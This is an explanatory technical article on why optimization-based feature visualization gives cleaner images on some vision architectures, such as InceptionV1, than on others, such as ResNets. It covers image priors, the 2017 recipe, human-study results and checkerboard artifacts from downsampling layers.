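# Why optimization-based feature visualization works better on some vision architectures than others

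## Feature visualization and the networks it is applied to

Feature visualization, sometimes called activation maximization, is a way of finding out what a trained neural network responds to. A researcher picks part of the network, often a single neuron, and an optimizer gradually changes an image of random noise to activate that part as strongly as possible. The method goes back to a 2009 technical report by Dumitru Erhan and colleagues. Its best-known images come from InceptionV1, a 2014 image classifier also called GoogLeNet, and show distorted but recognizable dog snouts, wheels, palm trees and billiard balls. The same procedure produced noisier images on ResNets, which won the main image-classification contest in 2015, and on many later models. People have proposed several explanations, but nobody seems to have published an experiment that isolates the cause.

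An alternative to constructing an image is to search a collection of photographs for those that activate the neuron most, called its dataset examples. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert argue in *Feature Visualization* (Distill, 2017) that optimization has an advantage because it separates what causes a neuron to fire from what merely accompanies the cause. If every photograph that excites a neuron shows a dog on grass, the photographs alone don't show whether the dog or the grass matters. The drawback of optimization is that, without constraints, it can produce images that don't look like anything.

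### The objective and the loop

Training a network means adjusting its weights while the images stay fixed. Feature visualization turns this around: the weights stay frozen and the pixels change. For an image $x$ and a unit $i$ with activation $a_i(x)$, Yosinski, Clune and colleagues (2015), in *Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization*, state the goal as

$$x^* = \arg\max_x \big( a_i(x) - R_\theta(x) \big)$$

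where $R_\theta$ is a penalty that grows as the image looks less natural. The penalty is one kind of image prior, the general name for any assumption about natural images that a researcher builds into the optimization. Setting $R_\theta$ to zero leaves the bare activation.

No formula gives $x^*$ directly. The problem is non-convex, as *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* (2025) notes, so there can be many local peaks, and the optimizer has to climb from wherever it starts:

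1. Fill the image with random noise.
2. Run the image through the network and read off the activation of the chosen unit.
3. Compute the gradient $\partial a_i / \partial x$ by backpropagation. For each pixel and each color, the gradient gives the direction and rate at which a small change would raise the activation.
4. Move the image a small distance along the gradient, apply the prior, and return to step 2.

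Yosinski and colleagues write one pass of this loop as

$$x \leftarrow r_\theta\!\left( x + \eta \, \frac{\partial a_i}{\partial x} \right)$$

with $\eta$ the step size and $r_\theta$ an operation that makes the image slightly more regular. Multiplying every pixel by a number just under 1 is such an operation, since it keeps a few extreme pixels from dominating. So is a slight blur every few steps. Yosinski and colleagues worked on a near copy of AlexNet, an older classifier, and chose their settings by looking at the images from 300 random combinations.

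The objective has barely changed since. *Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features* (2025) still subtracts a weighted regularizer from the summed activations of the chosen neurons. *SALVE* (2025) penalizes large pixel values and differences between neighboring pixels, but its target is a feature found by a second network trained on the activations of the first.

Feature visualization can maximize different parts of a network, such as a single neuron or a whole channel. Each layer of a convolutional network outputs a stack of two-dimensional grids called channels, and each channel records how strongly one learned filter responds at every position in the image. A neuron is one cell of one channel. Maximizing a neuron produces an image with the preferred pattern in one place. Maximizing a channel favors the pattern everywhere, so in early layers the result looks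 like tiled wallpaper. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert used the channel objective for most of their images.

A researcher can also optimize an image for an output class, by maximizing either the class's logit or its probability. The logit is the raw score a classifier computes for each class, and the softmax function converts these scores into probabilities that sum to one. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert got better-looking images by maximizing logits. The standard explanation is that an optimizer can raise the probability of "dog" by lowering the scores of other classes, without adding anything doglike to the image. They also suggest that the softmax may simply be hard to optimize through. The usual numerical remedy for this did not help in their experience, which is some evidence against the second explanation, but they leave the question open.

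### What happens without an image prior

Optimizing an image only to maximize a neuron's activation fails, even on InceptionV1. The image fills with high-frequency noise, fine pixel-scale patterns that strongly activate the network but mean nothing to people. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert found that carefully tuning the learning rate does not prevent this. After long optimization, some of what the neuron detects appears, but the noise still dominates.

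Anyone can repeat the demonstration with Lucid, an open-source library released by the same group. A Lucid notebook first optimizes the pixels of a 64-pixel-wide image to visualize channel 452 in a middle layer of InceptionV1. This run uses no penalties or transformations and saves the image at intervals up to step 2,048. The notebook then visualizes the same channel with penalties on noise, with random transformations, and finally with the full set of methods described below.

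The clean visualizations of InceptionV1 reflect both the network and an image prior. Architectures differ in degree, based on how much noise there is to suppress and how much remains under a given prior.

The cause of the noise is only partly understood. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert think an important part of it comes from the layers that shrink the grid, which leave checkerboard patterns in the gradient. They also think the noise is closely related to adversarial examples, images with tiny changes that fool a classifier. Yosinski and colleagues offer a different hypothesis, based on how strongly different filters activate. The first layer of a convolutional network consists largely of edge detectors, some tuned to coarse edges and some to fine ones. Averaged over four separately trained networks, the five coarsest edge filters had a mean activation of 90 on photographs from ImageNet, the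 standard collection for training classifiers, and the five finest had 5.4. For a second-layer unit to take account of both, its weights from the fine filters may have to be larger. Backpropagation multiplies by those same weights when it computes the gradient for the pixels, so the gradient would end up with too much fine detail.

Yosinski and colleagues call this explanation tentative. If it is right, it should hold for more or less any convolutional network trained on photographs, since the imbalance probably comes from the photographs, which carry more energy at coarse scales than at fine ones. It would then be a good explanation of why noise shows up in all these networks, but would do little to explain why ResNets have more of it.

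Quality also varies a good deal between layers of InceptionV1. The appendix to *Feature Visualization* shows every channel from the first Inception layer to the last, and recommends layer 4c, in the middle, as the most rewarding. The images are harder to interpret by layer 5a, and in 5b, the last layer, they become "mostly nonsensical collages." Comparing a late ResNet layer with a middle layer of InceptionV1 would therefore confuse the effect of the layer with that of the architecture.

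### The 2017 recipe

Most people use "feature visualization" to mean the procedure in the 2017 Distill article. This procedure has no explicit penalty $R_\theta$. Its prior comes instead from how the program represents the image and how it transforms the image before each optimization step.

**Representation.** The optimizer adjusts the image's Fourier coefficients rather than its pixels. These coefficients describe the image as a sum of waves, from broad gradients to pixel-scale detail. In photographs the coarse waves carry far more energy than the fine ones, so the program rescales the coefficients until all frequencies have equal energy. This Fourier parameterization is meant to give the optimizer variables that are roughly independent of one another. Neighboring pixels in a photograph are strongly correlated, and because that correlation is the same all over the image, the Fourier transform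 removes it.

Red, green and blue values also rise and fall together, and the Fourier transform does not remove this correlation, so colors need separate treatment. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert measured the correlations between colors in the training set and factored the correlation matrix with a Cholesky decomposition to build a map from three uncorrelated values to ordinary colors. The optimizer works on the uncorrelated values.

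The recipe runs the Adam optimizer for 2,560 steps at a learning rate of 0.05. Adam is a form of gradient ascent (or descent) that adapts the step size for each variable separately.

**Transformations.** At every step the program applies the following operations to the image, in this order, before the network sees it:

1. Pad the image by 16 pixels, to avoid artifacts at the edges.
2. Shift it by up to 16 pixels in a random direction.
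3. Scale it by a factor drawn from 0.95, 0.975, 1, 1.025 and 1.05.
4. Rotate it by a random whole number of degrees between −5 and 5.
5. Shift it again, by up to 8 pixels.
6. Crop the padding.

The gradient then flows back through the network and these operations into the Fourier coefficients. The transformations suppress high-frequency noise because its effect on a neuron depends on exact alignment. A ripple two pixels wide that excites a neuron in one position may have no effect, or the opposite effect, after a shift of one pixel, so its contributions tend to cancel over many steps. The outline of a wheel still has its effect after a shift and a tilt. This kind of prior is called transformation robustness.

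The recipe is still in use. *Probing the Probes* (2025), a study of directions in activation space that represent concepts, notes that naive optimization "often produces high-frequency artifacts" and so adopts the 2017 method, with random rotation, scaling and cropping. The recipe is also easy to apply to other networks, because Lucid has offered one interface to 27 vision models since version 0.3. But the settings in the list were used to produce a set of InceptionV1 images, and they may not suit the other 26 models.

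### Why rescaling frequencies is preconditioning

The Fourier parameterization is a form of preconditioning, a change of variables that alters the direction and speed of gradient ascent without changing any image's score. It does not filter out fine detail, because rescaled Fourier coefficients can represent every image that pixels can, including pure noise.

Some algebra makes this concrete. Let $z$ be the rescaled coefficients and let $x = Az$, where $A$ multiplies the coefficient at each frequency $f$ by a scale $s(f)$ and converts the result to pixels. By the chain rule, the gradient with respect to $z$ is $A^\top \nabla_x a_i$. A step of size $\eta$ in $z$ then moves the image by

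$$\Delta x = \eta \, A A^\top \nabla_x a_i$$

whereas a step in pixels would move it by $\eta \, \nabla_x a_i$. The factor $AA^\top$ multiplies the part of the gradient at frequency $f$ by $s(f)^2$. In photographs the strength of a wave falls roughly as $1/f$, so $s(f)$ does as well, and a ripple ten times finer moves a hundredth as far for the same gradient. (Adam makes the contrast milder, nearer a tenth, because it evens out the step sizes across the variables.) Since $A$ is invertible, the peaks of $a_i(Az)$ are the peaks of $a_i(x)$.

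Preconditioning leaves the peaks of the objective unchanged, yet the resulting image looks very different. Preconditioning may only save time, in which case pixel-based ascent would reach the same image given enough steps. Or the landscape may have many local peaks, and preconditioning may lead to a different one. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert considered both explanations and could not decide between them. Ordinary gradient ascent keeps improving as the number of steps grows exponentially, which suggests that it is merely slow. But with every other regularizer switched off, the preconditioner still seems to reduce high-frequency patterns, which suggests that it affects which peak is reached. The researchers add that differences in settings make a fully fair comparison hard.

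The recipe stops after 2,560 steps, quite possibly well short of any peak, so the picture depends on how fast each pattern grew during optimization as well as on what activates the unit most strongly. When architectures are compared under identical settings, a network whose gradient contains more high-frequency energy would therefore give a noisier picture, even if its units detect the same things.

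### Style transfer, a sibling method

Much of the experimental evidence about architectures concerns style transfer, which redraws the content of one picture in the style of another. Here too the weights stay frozen while an optimizer changes the image, but the targets come from real pictures. Leon Gatys and colleagues introduced the method, and *Exploring the Neural Algorithm of Artistic Style* (2016) describes it as gradient descent from random noise on two quantities at once. The content loss is the squared difference between the activations of the new image and those of the content picture in an upper layer. The style loss compares Gram matrices. If $F^l_i(p)$ is the response of filter $i$ in layer $l$ at position $p$, the Gram matrix of that layer has the entries

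$$G^l_{ij} = \sum_p F^l_i(p)\, F^l_j(p)$$

and the style loss adds up the squared differences between the two images' Gram matrices over several layers. A large entry means that features $i$ and $j$ tend to occur together; the sum over positions discards where they occur, which is roughly why the matrix captures brushwork and leaves out the layout. *Demystifying Neural Style Transfer* (2017) proves that matching Gram matrices amounts to minimizing a particular distance between the distributions of activations in the two images. That marks an important difference from feature visualization. Style transfer looks for activations that a real picture has already produced, while feature visualization pushes one activation as high as it will go, often beyond anything a photograph would cause. A finding about style transfer is relevant evidence for feature visualization, but it may not carry over.

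### Five architectures

Five networks or network families recur in this literature, and the first four are convolutional. A convolution slides a small filter across a grid. With a stride of 2, the filter moves two cells at a time, which halves the grid's width and height. Max pooling also shrinks the grid, by keeping only the largest value in each small window. Batch normalization rescales the activations in each channel to a common average and spread, using statistics gathered during training. A residual connection, also called a skip connection, adds a block's input to its output. *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2015), which introduced ResNets, writes this as $y = F(x) + x$, so the block's layers have to learn only the change $F(x)$.

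| Network | Year | Depth | Residual connections | Batch normalization | Downsampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 2012 | 8 layers | No | No | One convolution with stride 4, then three max pools |
| VGG-16 and VGG-19 | 2014 | 16 or 19 layers | No | No | Five 2×2 max pools with stride 2; every convolution has stride 1 |
| InceptionV1 | 2014 | 22 layers | No | Not in the original; a later version has it | One 7×7 convolution with stride 2, then four 3×3 max pools with stride 2 |
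| ResNet-50 | 2015 | 50 layers | Yes | Yes, after every convolution | One 7×7 convolution and one 3×3 max pool, both with stride 2, then stride-2 convolutions at the start of three stages |
| Vision transformer | 2020 | 12 to 32 blocks | Yes | No; it uses layer normalization | Once, at the input, into 16×16-pixel patches |

The AlexNet row follows the layer description in *Visualizing and Comparing Convolutional Neural Networks* (2014). In *Very Deep Convolutional Networks for Large-Scale Image Recognition*, Simonyan and Zisserman (2014) designed VGG as a plain stack of small filters. They tried an older kind of normalization in one shallow version, saw no benefit, and left it out of the deeper ones. They also observed that InceptionV1 shrinks its grids more in the first layers than VGG does.

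InceptionV1, introduced in *Going Deeper with Convolutions* (Szegedy, Liu and colleagues, 2014), has a less regular design. It is built from modules that run 1×1, 3×3 and 5×5 convolutions and a pooling step in parallel, then concatenate the results, whereas a ResNet block combines its branches by addition.

The vision transformer drops convolutional layers almost entirely. In *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*, Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020) applied a transformer, the architecture behind modern language models, to a sequence of image patches. The usual setup, described in *Effective Theory of Transformers at Initialization* (2023), splits the image into 196 non-overlapping patches and uses one linear map to turn the 768 numbers in each patch into a vector. The grid of patches stays the same size through all later layers.

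Versions of ResNet-50 apply stride 2 in the first block of each of three stages, but they differ in which of the block's convolutions has it. *Aggregated Residual Transformations for Deep Neural Networks* (2016), following publicly available ResNet code, places it in the 3×3 convolution. The choice affects the gradient because a 1×1 convolution with stride 2 skips three quarters of the cells in its input, while a 3×3 one uses them all.

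The InceptionV1 weights in Lucid, which produced the famous images, almost certainly lack batch normalization. *An Overview of Early Vision in InceptionV1* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) remarks that the network predated the adoption of both batch normalization and Adam. That remark is about the network's age, not its layers, but it fits the 2014 paper, whose layer-by-layer table lists no batch normalization. TF-Slim, a Google code library, distributes another InceptionV1 that does use it, as the loading code in *Copy a Pretrained Network between Frameworks* shows, so a result on one version may not hold for the other.

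Olah, Cammarata and colleagues describe the edge and color filters in the first layer of the original InceptionV1 as messier than those of other models, and guess that the gradient did not reach the early layers well during training. So the clean visualizations can't simply be a sign of better training.

ResNet-50 differs from InceptionV1 in every column of the table. It is more than twice as deep, has residual connections and batch normalization, and does most of its later downsampling with strided convolutions, where InceptionV1 uses max pools. Any one of these differences, or several together, could explain a noisier picture from ResNet-50.

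## How large the difference between architectures is

Someone who says that feature visualization works better on InceptionV1 than on ResNet-50 could mean any of four things:

- The images contain less high-frequency noise.
- People can recognize something in them.
- The images help people predict which photographs will activate the unit.
- The images are faithful, meaning that they show what drives the unit on real photographs.

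A program can measure the noise. If $\hat{x}(f)$ is the Fourier coefficient of image $x$ at frequency $f$, the share of the image's energy above a cutoff $f_0$ is

$$H(x) = \frac{\sum_{|f| > f_0} |\hat{x}(f)|^2}{\sum_f |\hat{x}(f)|^2}$$

Blurring any image lowers $H$, so $H$ is useful for comparing two networks only if both get the same image prior. A low value isn't always good, because some units respond to fine textures, and *Feature Visualization* notes that penalties on high frequencies discourage legitimate edges along with the noise. In practice, people mostly judge noise by eye.

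The optimized image for unit 143 in layer 4a of InceptionV1 is recognizable and fairly free of noise, but it misrepresents the unit. It looks like the top of a dog's head, with two eyes and downward-curving edges, so a viewer would conclude that the unit detects dog heads. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert then optimized several images at once, with an extra term that rewarded differences between them. Some of the results had no eyes, and one had edges that curved upward. The unit seems to respond mostly to fur texture. Its dataset examples are broadly consistent with this, and one of them is a spoon with the color and texture of dog fur.

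A visualization that is easier to recognize can also be less faithful. Unit 55 in layer 4e responds to cats, foxes and cars, so a jumble of faces and car bodies would represent it more accurately than a tidy picture of a cat, though the cat would be easier to recognize. People can also predict correctly from an unfaithful image, for example if its colors happen to match those of the right photograph.

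### Where the claim comes from

The 2017 Distill article doesn't claim that feature visualization fails on ResNets. All its images come from InceptionV1, and it doesn't compare architectures.

A remark by Chris Olah, the article's first author, comes closer. In a footnote to *Adversarially Robust Neural Style Transfer*, Nakano (2019) mentions that other researchers had made feature visualization work without any image prior on adversarially robust classifiers, which are networks whose outputs change little under small, deliberately chosen perturbations. He adds that Olah told him in a chat that the technique also works well on VGG without priors. The remark is second-hand, and Nakano gives no images, layers or settings for it.

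If Olah's remark is right, VGG can be visualized without a prior, which makes it easier to visualize than InceptionV1, which needs one. InceptionV1 would then be known as the network that works partly because the 2017 article happened to use it. Olah doesn't mention ordinary ResNets in the remark, though Nakano's surrounding discussion is about why VGG behaves differently from them.

Some of the claim's reputation may come from style transfer, where people have complained about ResNets for years. *Diverse feature visualizations reveal invariances in early layers of deep neural networks* (Cadena, Weis and colleagues, 2018) mentions as common knowledge that practitioners get substantially better textures and style transfer results from VGG than from residual networks.

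### Optimized images from ResNets

Researchers report partial success with feature visualization on ResNets. In *Interpretation of ResNet by Visualization of Preferred Stimulus in Receptive Fields*, Kobayashi and Shouno (2020) trained a 34-layer ResNet on ImageNet and optimized images for single neurons and whole channels. The images made sense in the lower layers. Higher layers were harder, and although the channel images looked good, they changed with the experimental conditions.

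These images are weak evidence of a problem with ResNets. Kobayashi and Shouno ran only about 31 optimization steps, compared with 2,560 in the 2017 recipe, and the only prior they describe is a penalty on the size of the pixel values. They also had trouble with the higher layers when they used a method without optimization, averaging the patches of real photographs that activate a neuron, so the optimizer may not be the cause. They trained a second network, without residual connections, but published optimized images only for the ResNet.

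*Interpreting the Residual Stream of ResNet18* (2024) uses the 2017 method, as implemented in the PyTorch library Lucent, with nearly the original settings apart from the size of the random shifts. The images were good enough to support an analysis of the network from its second residual block onward. The study leaves out the first block because its input comes from a max pooling layer and the gradient there was often zero. An optimizer with no gradient has no direction to move in, so it may produce no useful image, which is a different failure from producing a noisy one.

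Comparisons by eye can also show large differences between fairly similar networks. *Convolutional Neural Networks Do Work with Pre-Defined Filters* (2024) compares images from an ordinary ResNet18 with those from PFNet18, a network whose filters are fixed in advance. Both networks learned to classify two small collections, one of objects such as motorbikes and saxophones and the other of flowers. Both gave object-specific images, but PFNet18's looked more convincing, and a search through many other ResNet18 images found none as good. The people who proposed PFNet18 judged how recognizable the images were. The comparison suggests that image quality depends on the filters and the training data as well as on whether the network is a ResNet.

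### How well the images work on InceptionV1

Experiments with human participants can measure whether images help people predict what activates a unit. *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2020) did this for InceptionV1. In each trial, a participant saw two photographs and had to pick the one that strongly activated a certain channel. The other activated it very little. Reference images illustrated the channel, and were either optimized images made with the 2017 method or dataset examples. Participants who saw no reference images were right about 50% of the time, which is the rate expected from guessing.

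Ten people took part in the first experiment and 23 in the second, which also varied the number of reference images. The table gives the share of correct answers, with ranges of two standard errors.

| Experiment and reference images | Optimized images | Dataset examples |
|---|---|---|
| First: nine strongly and nine weakly activating | 82 ± 4% | 92 ± 2% |
| Second: nine strongly and nine weakly activating | 72 ± 4% | 91 ± 3% |
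| Second: one strongly activating | 64 ± 5% | 73 ± 4% |

The optimized images helped participants, but photographs helped more, even on the network best known for feature visualization. With photographs, participants also answered about 3.7 seconds faster and were more confident. Participants who knew about convolutional networks did no better than those who didn't.

The first two rows use the same network, method and presentation, but their scores for optimized images differ by ten points. Gaps of a few points between architectures would be hard to interpret if the scores came from different groups of people.

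Borowski and colleagues also asked participants how intuitive the optimized images seemed. Opinions varied widely and averaged to neutral, so people could use images they didn't find particularly intuitive. The researchers were often surprised by participants' correct choices and couldn't explain them. A high score therefore doesn't prove that participants understood what the channel detects.

The test deliberately used extreme photographs to find out how helpful the images could be at best. The results provide little evidence about photographs that activate a channel moderately. They also don't show whether InceptionV1 is special, because the experiment tested no other network.

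### Nine networks compared

Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, ran the same kind of test on nine networks. Six of them differ in architecture:

- InceptionV1
- ResNet-50
- WideResNet-50, which has more channels per layer
- DenseNet-201, in which layers receive the outputs of many earlier layers
- ConvNeXt-B, a convolutional network with design ideas borrowed from transformers
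- ViT-B, a vision transformer

The other three models each use one of these architectures but were trained differently. CLIP ResNet-50 and CLIP ViT-B were trained to match images with captions, using 400 million examples. The robust ResNet-50 was trained on images that an algorithm had perturbed to make it misclassify them.

The study tested 84 randomly chosen units from each network, and 30 crowd workers judged each unit. It collected more than 130,000 responses, of which 76,000 passed the quality checks.

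The dataset examples act as a control because they are photographs, which involve no optimization. If people find a network's units hard to understand from photographs too, the optimizer can't be the whole reason. With photographs, participants scored about 80% on every network, and most differences between networks were not statistically significant. ConvNeXt and the vision transformer scored lower than InceptionV1, and that gap must come from something other than optimization, such as the units themselves or the choice of layers.

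With optimized images, scores were lower for every network tested. The robust ResNet-50 scored substantially and significantly higher than the ordinary ResNet-50, although the two share an architecture. It also significantly beat every other network except InceptionV1. That places InceptionV1 near the top but doesn't show that it significantly beat the ordinary ResNet-50. Most differences between networks were not significant.

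This half of the study does not include vision transformers. Zimmermann and colleagues tried the standard method on them and got no visually coherent images. They also considered another group's adaptation, which seemed to produce intelligible images but adds large amounts of noise during optimization. They saw this as effectively a random search for images that happen to activate the unit, and when they removed or reduced the noise, the images became unintelligible again. Judged by how recognizable the images are, this gap is much larger than any in the ResNet studies.

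In a pilot for the study, members of the laboratory judged units from InceptionV1 and the robust ResNet-50, and their scores for the two networks differed by ten percentage points on average, with a standard deviation of 15. The researchers decided that a ten-point difference would matter in practice and chose enough units to detect it. They conclude that there are no practically relevant differences between the networks. But scores with photographs ranged only from 50%, the score expected from guessing, to about 80%, so ten points is a third of that range. The study could have missed a five-point gap, which could still matter to someone choosing a network to interpret.

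The project page for *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* makes a less cautious claim, that InceptionV1 is "still more interpretable than eight state-of-the-art vision models." This may be true of the averages, but the significance tests support only part of it.

The advantage of optimized images also depends on the test being easy. For ResNet-50 and CLIP ResNet-50, a harder test replaced the most extreme photographs with slightly less extreme ones, from the 99th percentile of the unit's activations. Scores with optimized images fell close to chance, and scores with dataset examples also dropped sharply. So for these two ResNets, optimized images reveal little about how a unit behaves outside its very strongest responses. The study did not run the harder test on InceptionV1, and its optimized images might do just as badly.

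### Whether the gap comes from the optimization

One pattern in the nine-network study does point to the optimization as a cause. Scores with optimized images fell as a network's ImageNet accuracy rose, while scores with dataset examples showed no such trend. If newer and more accurate networks just had more confusing units, scores with dataset examples should have fallen too. However, the pattern rests on only seven networks, because the transformers had no optimized images, and the more accurate networks were also larger, newer and trained differently.

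A much larger study, *Measuring Mechanistic Interpretability at Scale Without Humans* (Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel, 2024), weakens this contrast. It replaced the participants with a program that uses a model of how similar two images look to people. The program compares each of the two test photographs with the strongly and weakly activating reference images, then converts the similarities into a probability of answering correctly. Its average scores for the nine networks correlated at 0.98 with the human participants' scores. For individual units the correlation was 0.80, about as high as the noise in the human data allows.

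The researchers then scored more than 70 million units in 835 networks, using dataset examples as the references. This time, the more accurate networks had lower scores. Scores also fell within a network during training as its accuracy rose. So at least part of the decline in newer networks appears even without optimized images. Optimization may still lower scores further for some architectures, as the seven-network trend suggests, but the evidence for that is limited.

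### What else differs between the networks

The choice of units can affect the result more than the choice of architecture. In the 2024 study, Zimmermann and colleagues used their program to pick the 42 easiest and 42 hardest units that they had not yet tested in InceptionV1 and in a ResNet-50. The easiest averaged 0.99 in both networks, while the hardest averaged 0.63 in InceptionV1 and 0.59 in the ResNet. New participants confirmed that the groups differed in the predicted order. Someone could therefore make either network look better by choosing which units to test.

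Hand-picking may matter less for the famous InceptionV1 images than readers might expect. Borowski and colleagues compared channels that looked particularly interpretable with randomly chosen ones. Participants did slightly better on the hand-picked channels, but the difference was not significant with either kind of reference image. Readers can also check the picks in the appendix to *Feature Visualization*. However, the test had only ten participants, so it could easily have missed a moderate effect, and it did not cover the images people choose to illustrate failures on a ResNet.

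Even with random sampling, some of InceptionV1's apparent advantage in the nine-network study could come from the choice of layers. The InceptionV1 units all came from the ends of its Inception modules, while the researchers also drew units from inside the blocks of the other convolutional networks, including from normalization layers. In the interactive plots for *Measuring Mechanistic Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, normalization layers mostly score below convolutional and linear ones.

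*Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization* (2019), a survey, gives two reasons why activation maximization is hard to use for comparing architectures: an image prior may favor one network over another, and networks of different depths often need different settings to give their best results. Using identical settings favors whichever network they suit, but tuning each network separately gives whoever does the tuning a lot of influence over the result.

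Zimmermann and colleagues tried to get around this by automating two choices for each unit. They found that values tuned on InceptionV1 carried over poorly, and that the best values sometimes differed even between two units in the same layer. Their procedure works as follows:

1. Run at least 2,500 steps of gradient ascent, then stop once the smoothed size of the gradient no longer shrinks.
2. Record the strongest activation that any dataset image causes, and check that an optimized image can exceed it.
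3. Increase the weight of the term that makes the images differ from one another, tenfold at a time, until the images no longer activate the unit as strongly as the best dataset image.
4. Use a binary search to find a weight close to the largest one that still works.

This makes the networks roughly comparable in activation but not in noise, since a noisy image can pass the activation test as easily as a clean one. The researchers say they could not revisit every choice built into the method. The scores therefore reflect what people can learn from images after some tuning, and someone who runs the original InceptionV1 settings on a ResNet might see a bigger gap.

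Even with perfect tuning, the effects of several architectural changes would be mixed together. WideResNet-50 differs from ResNet-50 mostly in width, and the CLIP and robust versions differ mostly in training. No two networks in the study differ only in residual connections, only in batch normalization or only in the type of downsampling.

Units in different architectures may also have learned to detect different things, in which case their images should look different. Cadena and colleagues used the same method to compare early layers of VGG-19 and ResNet-50 whose units respond to similarly sized regions of the image. To find what could change in an image without affecting a unit, they optimized a batch of images for each unit to be as different from one another as possible while keeping the average activation above 90% of its maximum.

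Cadena and colleagues found that a fair number of units in VGG-19 are texture detectors, which respond to a pattern of stripes or grid lines wherever the lines fall. To measure this, they optimized a texture larger than a unit's receptive field so that every crop of it would activate the unit. For a texture detector, the crops activated the unit nearly as strongly as images optimized for that unit alone. They found almost no texture detectors in the early layers of ResNet-50, where the crops looked quite different from the images that most strongly activated the units.

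The repeating patterns in channel images suit texture detectors, but they can hide the shape that a unit needs in one particular place. For instance, one VGG-19 unit responded most strongly to a circular pattern with rays, but its optimized texture looked like a field of slanted edges. If the early layers of ResNet-50 contain mostly units that need a shape in a particular place, channel images could make them look less meaningful than they are, even with no extra noise in the gradient. Cadena and colleagues did not test this, though they suggest that the shortage of texture detectors could explain why ResNets do worse at style transfer.

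## Checkerboard patterns from strided convolution and pooling

*Feature Visualization* (Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert) attributes high-frequency noise partly to strided convolutions and pooling. Architectures downsample in different ways, so these layers might also explain why some give noisier images than others. *Deconvolution and Checkerboard Artifacts* (Odena, Dumoulin and Olah, 2016) explains how the checkerboard patterns arise. It mainly covers networks that generate images, where the same arithmetic leaves a visible grid in the output.

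### The backward pass through a convolution

In one dimension, a convolution with $k$ weights $w_0, \dots, w_{k-1}$ and stride $s$ computes

$$y_o = \sum_{j=0}^{k-1} w_j \, x_{os+j}$$

Each output $y_o$ is a weighted sum of the $k$ neighboring inputs in its window, and the window moves $s$ inputs from one output to the next. Backpropagation reaches this layer with a number $g_o$ for each output, the rate at which the chosen unit's activation $a$ rises with $y_o$. By the chain rule, the gradient for input $p$ is

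$$\frac{\partial a}{\partial x_p} = \sum_{o,\,j \,:\, os+j=p} w_j \, g_o$$

So every output adds a copy of the kernel, scaled by $g_o$, to the inputs in its window, and the copies start $s$ positions apart. If the forward pass multiplies the input by a matrix $W$, the backward pass multiplies $g$ by $W^\top$, which is why people call the operation a transposed convolution. Image generators use the same operation to turn a small grid into a larger one. Odena, Dumoulin and Olah compare it to painting, where each point of the small grid paints a square on the large one. If the squares overlap unevenly, some places get more paint.

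*Fixed smooth convolutional layer for avoiding checkerboard artifacts in CNNs* (2020) also attributes checkerboard patterns in the gradients of image classifiers to downsampling layers, which these classifiers generally contain.

### Counting the overlap

If all the weights and all the $g_o$ equal 1, the gradient at an input is the number of windows that cover it. With a kernel of 3 and a stride of 2, the windows cover inputs 0 to 2, 2 to 4, 4 to 6 and so on. Inputs 2 and 4 lie in two windows, while inputs 1, 3 and 5 lie in one. The gradient therefore alternates between 1 and 2 regardless of the image.

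In general the count is $k/s$, rounded up for some inputs and down for others, so it is the same everywhere only if the stride divides the kernel size. In two dimensions the row and column counts multiply, which makes the unevenness worse.

| Kernel | Stride | Windows per input, one dimension | Windows per input, two dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 1 or 2 | 1, 2 or 4 |
| 7 | 2 | 3 or 4 | 9, 12 or 16 |
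| 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 2 | 1 or 0 | 1 for a quarter of the inputs, 0 for the rest |
| 16 | 16 | 1 | 1 |

A larger kernel weakens the checkerboard pattern. With a 7×7 kernel, the most-covered input position is covered about 1.8 times as often as the least-covered one, compared with four times as often for a 3×3 kernel.

Real weights differ from one another, and their values matter as much as the number of windows that contain each input. With a kernel of 3, a stride of 2 and a uniform $g$, the gradient is proportional to $w_0 + w_2$ at an input in two windows and to $w_1$ at an input in one, so the grid disappears only if $w_0 + w_2 = w_1$. Unequal weights can produce a grid even when every input lies in the same number of windows. *Smooth Deep Saliency* (2024) gives an example with a 2×2 kernel and a stride of 2, where every pixel lies in exactly one window. Three of the weights are 1 and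 the fourth is −1, so the gradient of the summed output is 1 at three of every four pixels and −1 at the fourth, which is a perfect grid.

In principle, a network could learn weights that compensate for uneven overlap. Odena, Dumoulin and Olah report that image generators struggle to do this, and that generators with even overlap still often learn kernels that cause similar, though milder, artifacts. Training can penalize a generator for a visible grid in its output, but a classifier's loss depends on its predictions and doesn't directly reward a smooth gradient, so there is little reason to expect its weights to compensate.

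### Max pooling

Max pooling has no weights to balance. Backpropagation sends all of $g_o$ to the largest input in the window, because a small change to any other input has no effect on the output. With 2×2 windows and a stride of 2, one input in four receives a gradient. With overlapping 3×3 windows and a stride of 2, at most one in four does, because the layer has a quarter as many outputs as inputs. An input that is the largest in all four of the windows that cover it receives the sum of their gradients.

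In each channel, max pooling's gradient is as sparse as that of a 1×1 convolution with a stride of 2. The convolution uses the same corner of every 2×2 block in every channel, whatever the image contains, while max pooling uses the position of the largest value, which varies with the channel and the image. In a layer with hundreds of channels, nearly every position probably receives gradient in some of them, so the gradient is uneven but doesn't have gaps at the same positions in every channel.

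Odena, Dumoulin and Olah noticed two kinds of artifact in images from DeepDream, a technique related to feature visualization that amplifies whatever a whole layer responds to. One was a regular checkerboard, and the other was a less organized high-frequency pattern that they believe comes from max pooling.

*Saliency strikes back* (2023) supports this with measurements of the gradient used in saliency maps, which show which pixels of a photograph matter to a classifier. The paper tracks how the gradient's power is spread over frequencies as the gradient passes back through a ResNet. The balance between high and low frequencies jumped at each max pooling layer between the blocks. Replacing those layers with average pooling clearly reduced the power at high frequencies.

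That ResNet evidently had several max pooling layers, whereas the usual ResNet-50 has one, near the input. InceptionV1 has four that shrink the grid, and VGG has five. If max pooling were the main source of noise in feature visualizations, InceptionV1 and VGG should produce the worst ones, but they have the best reputations.

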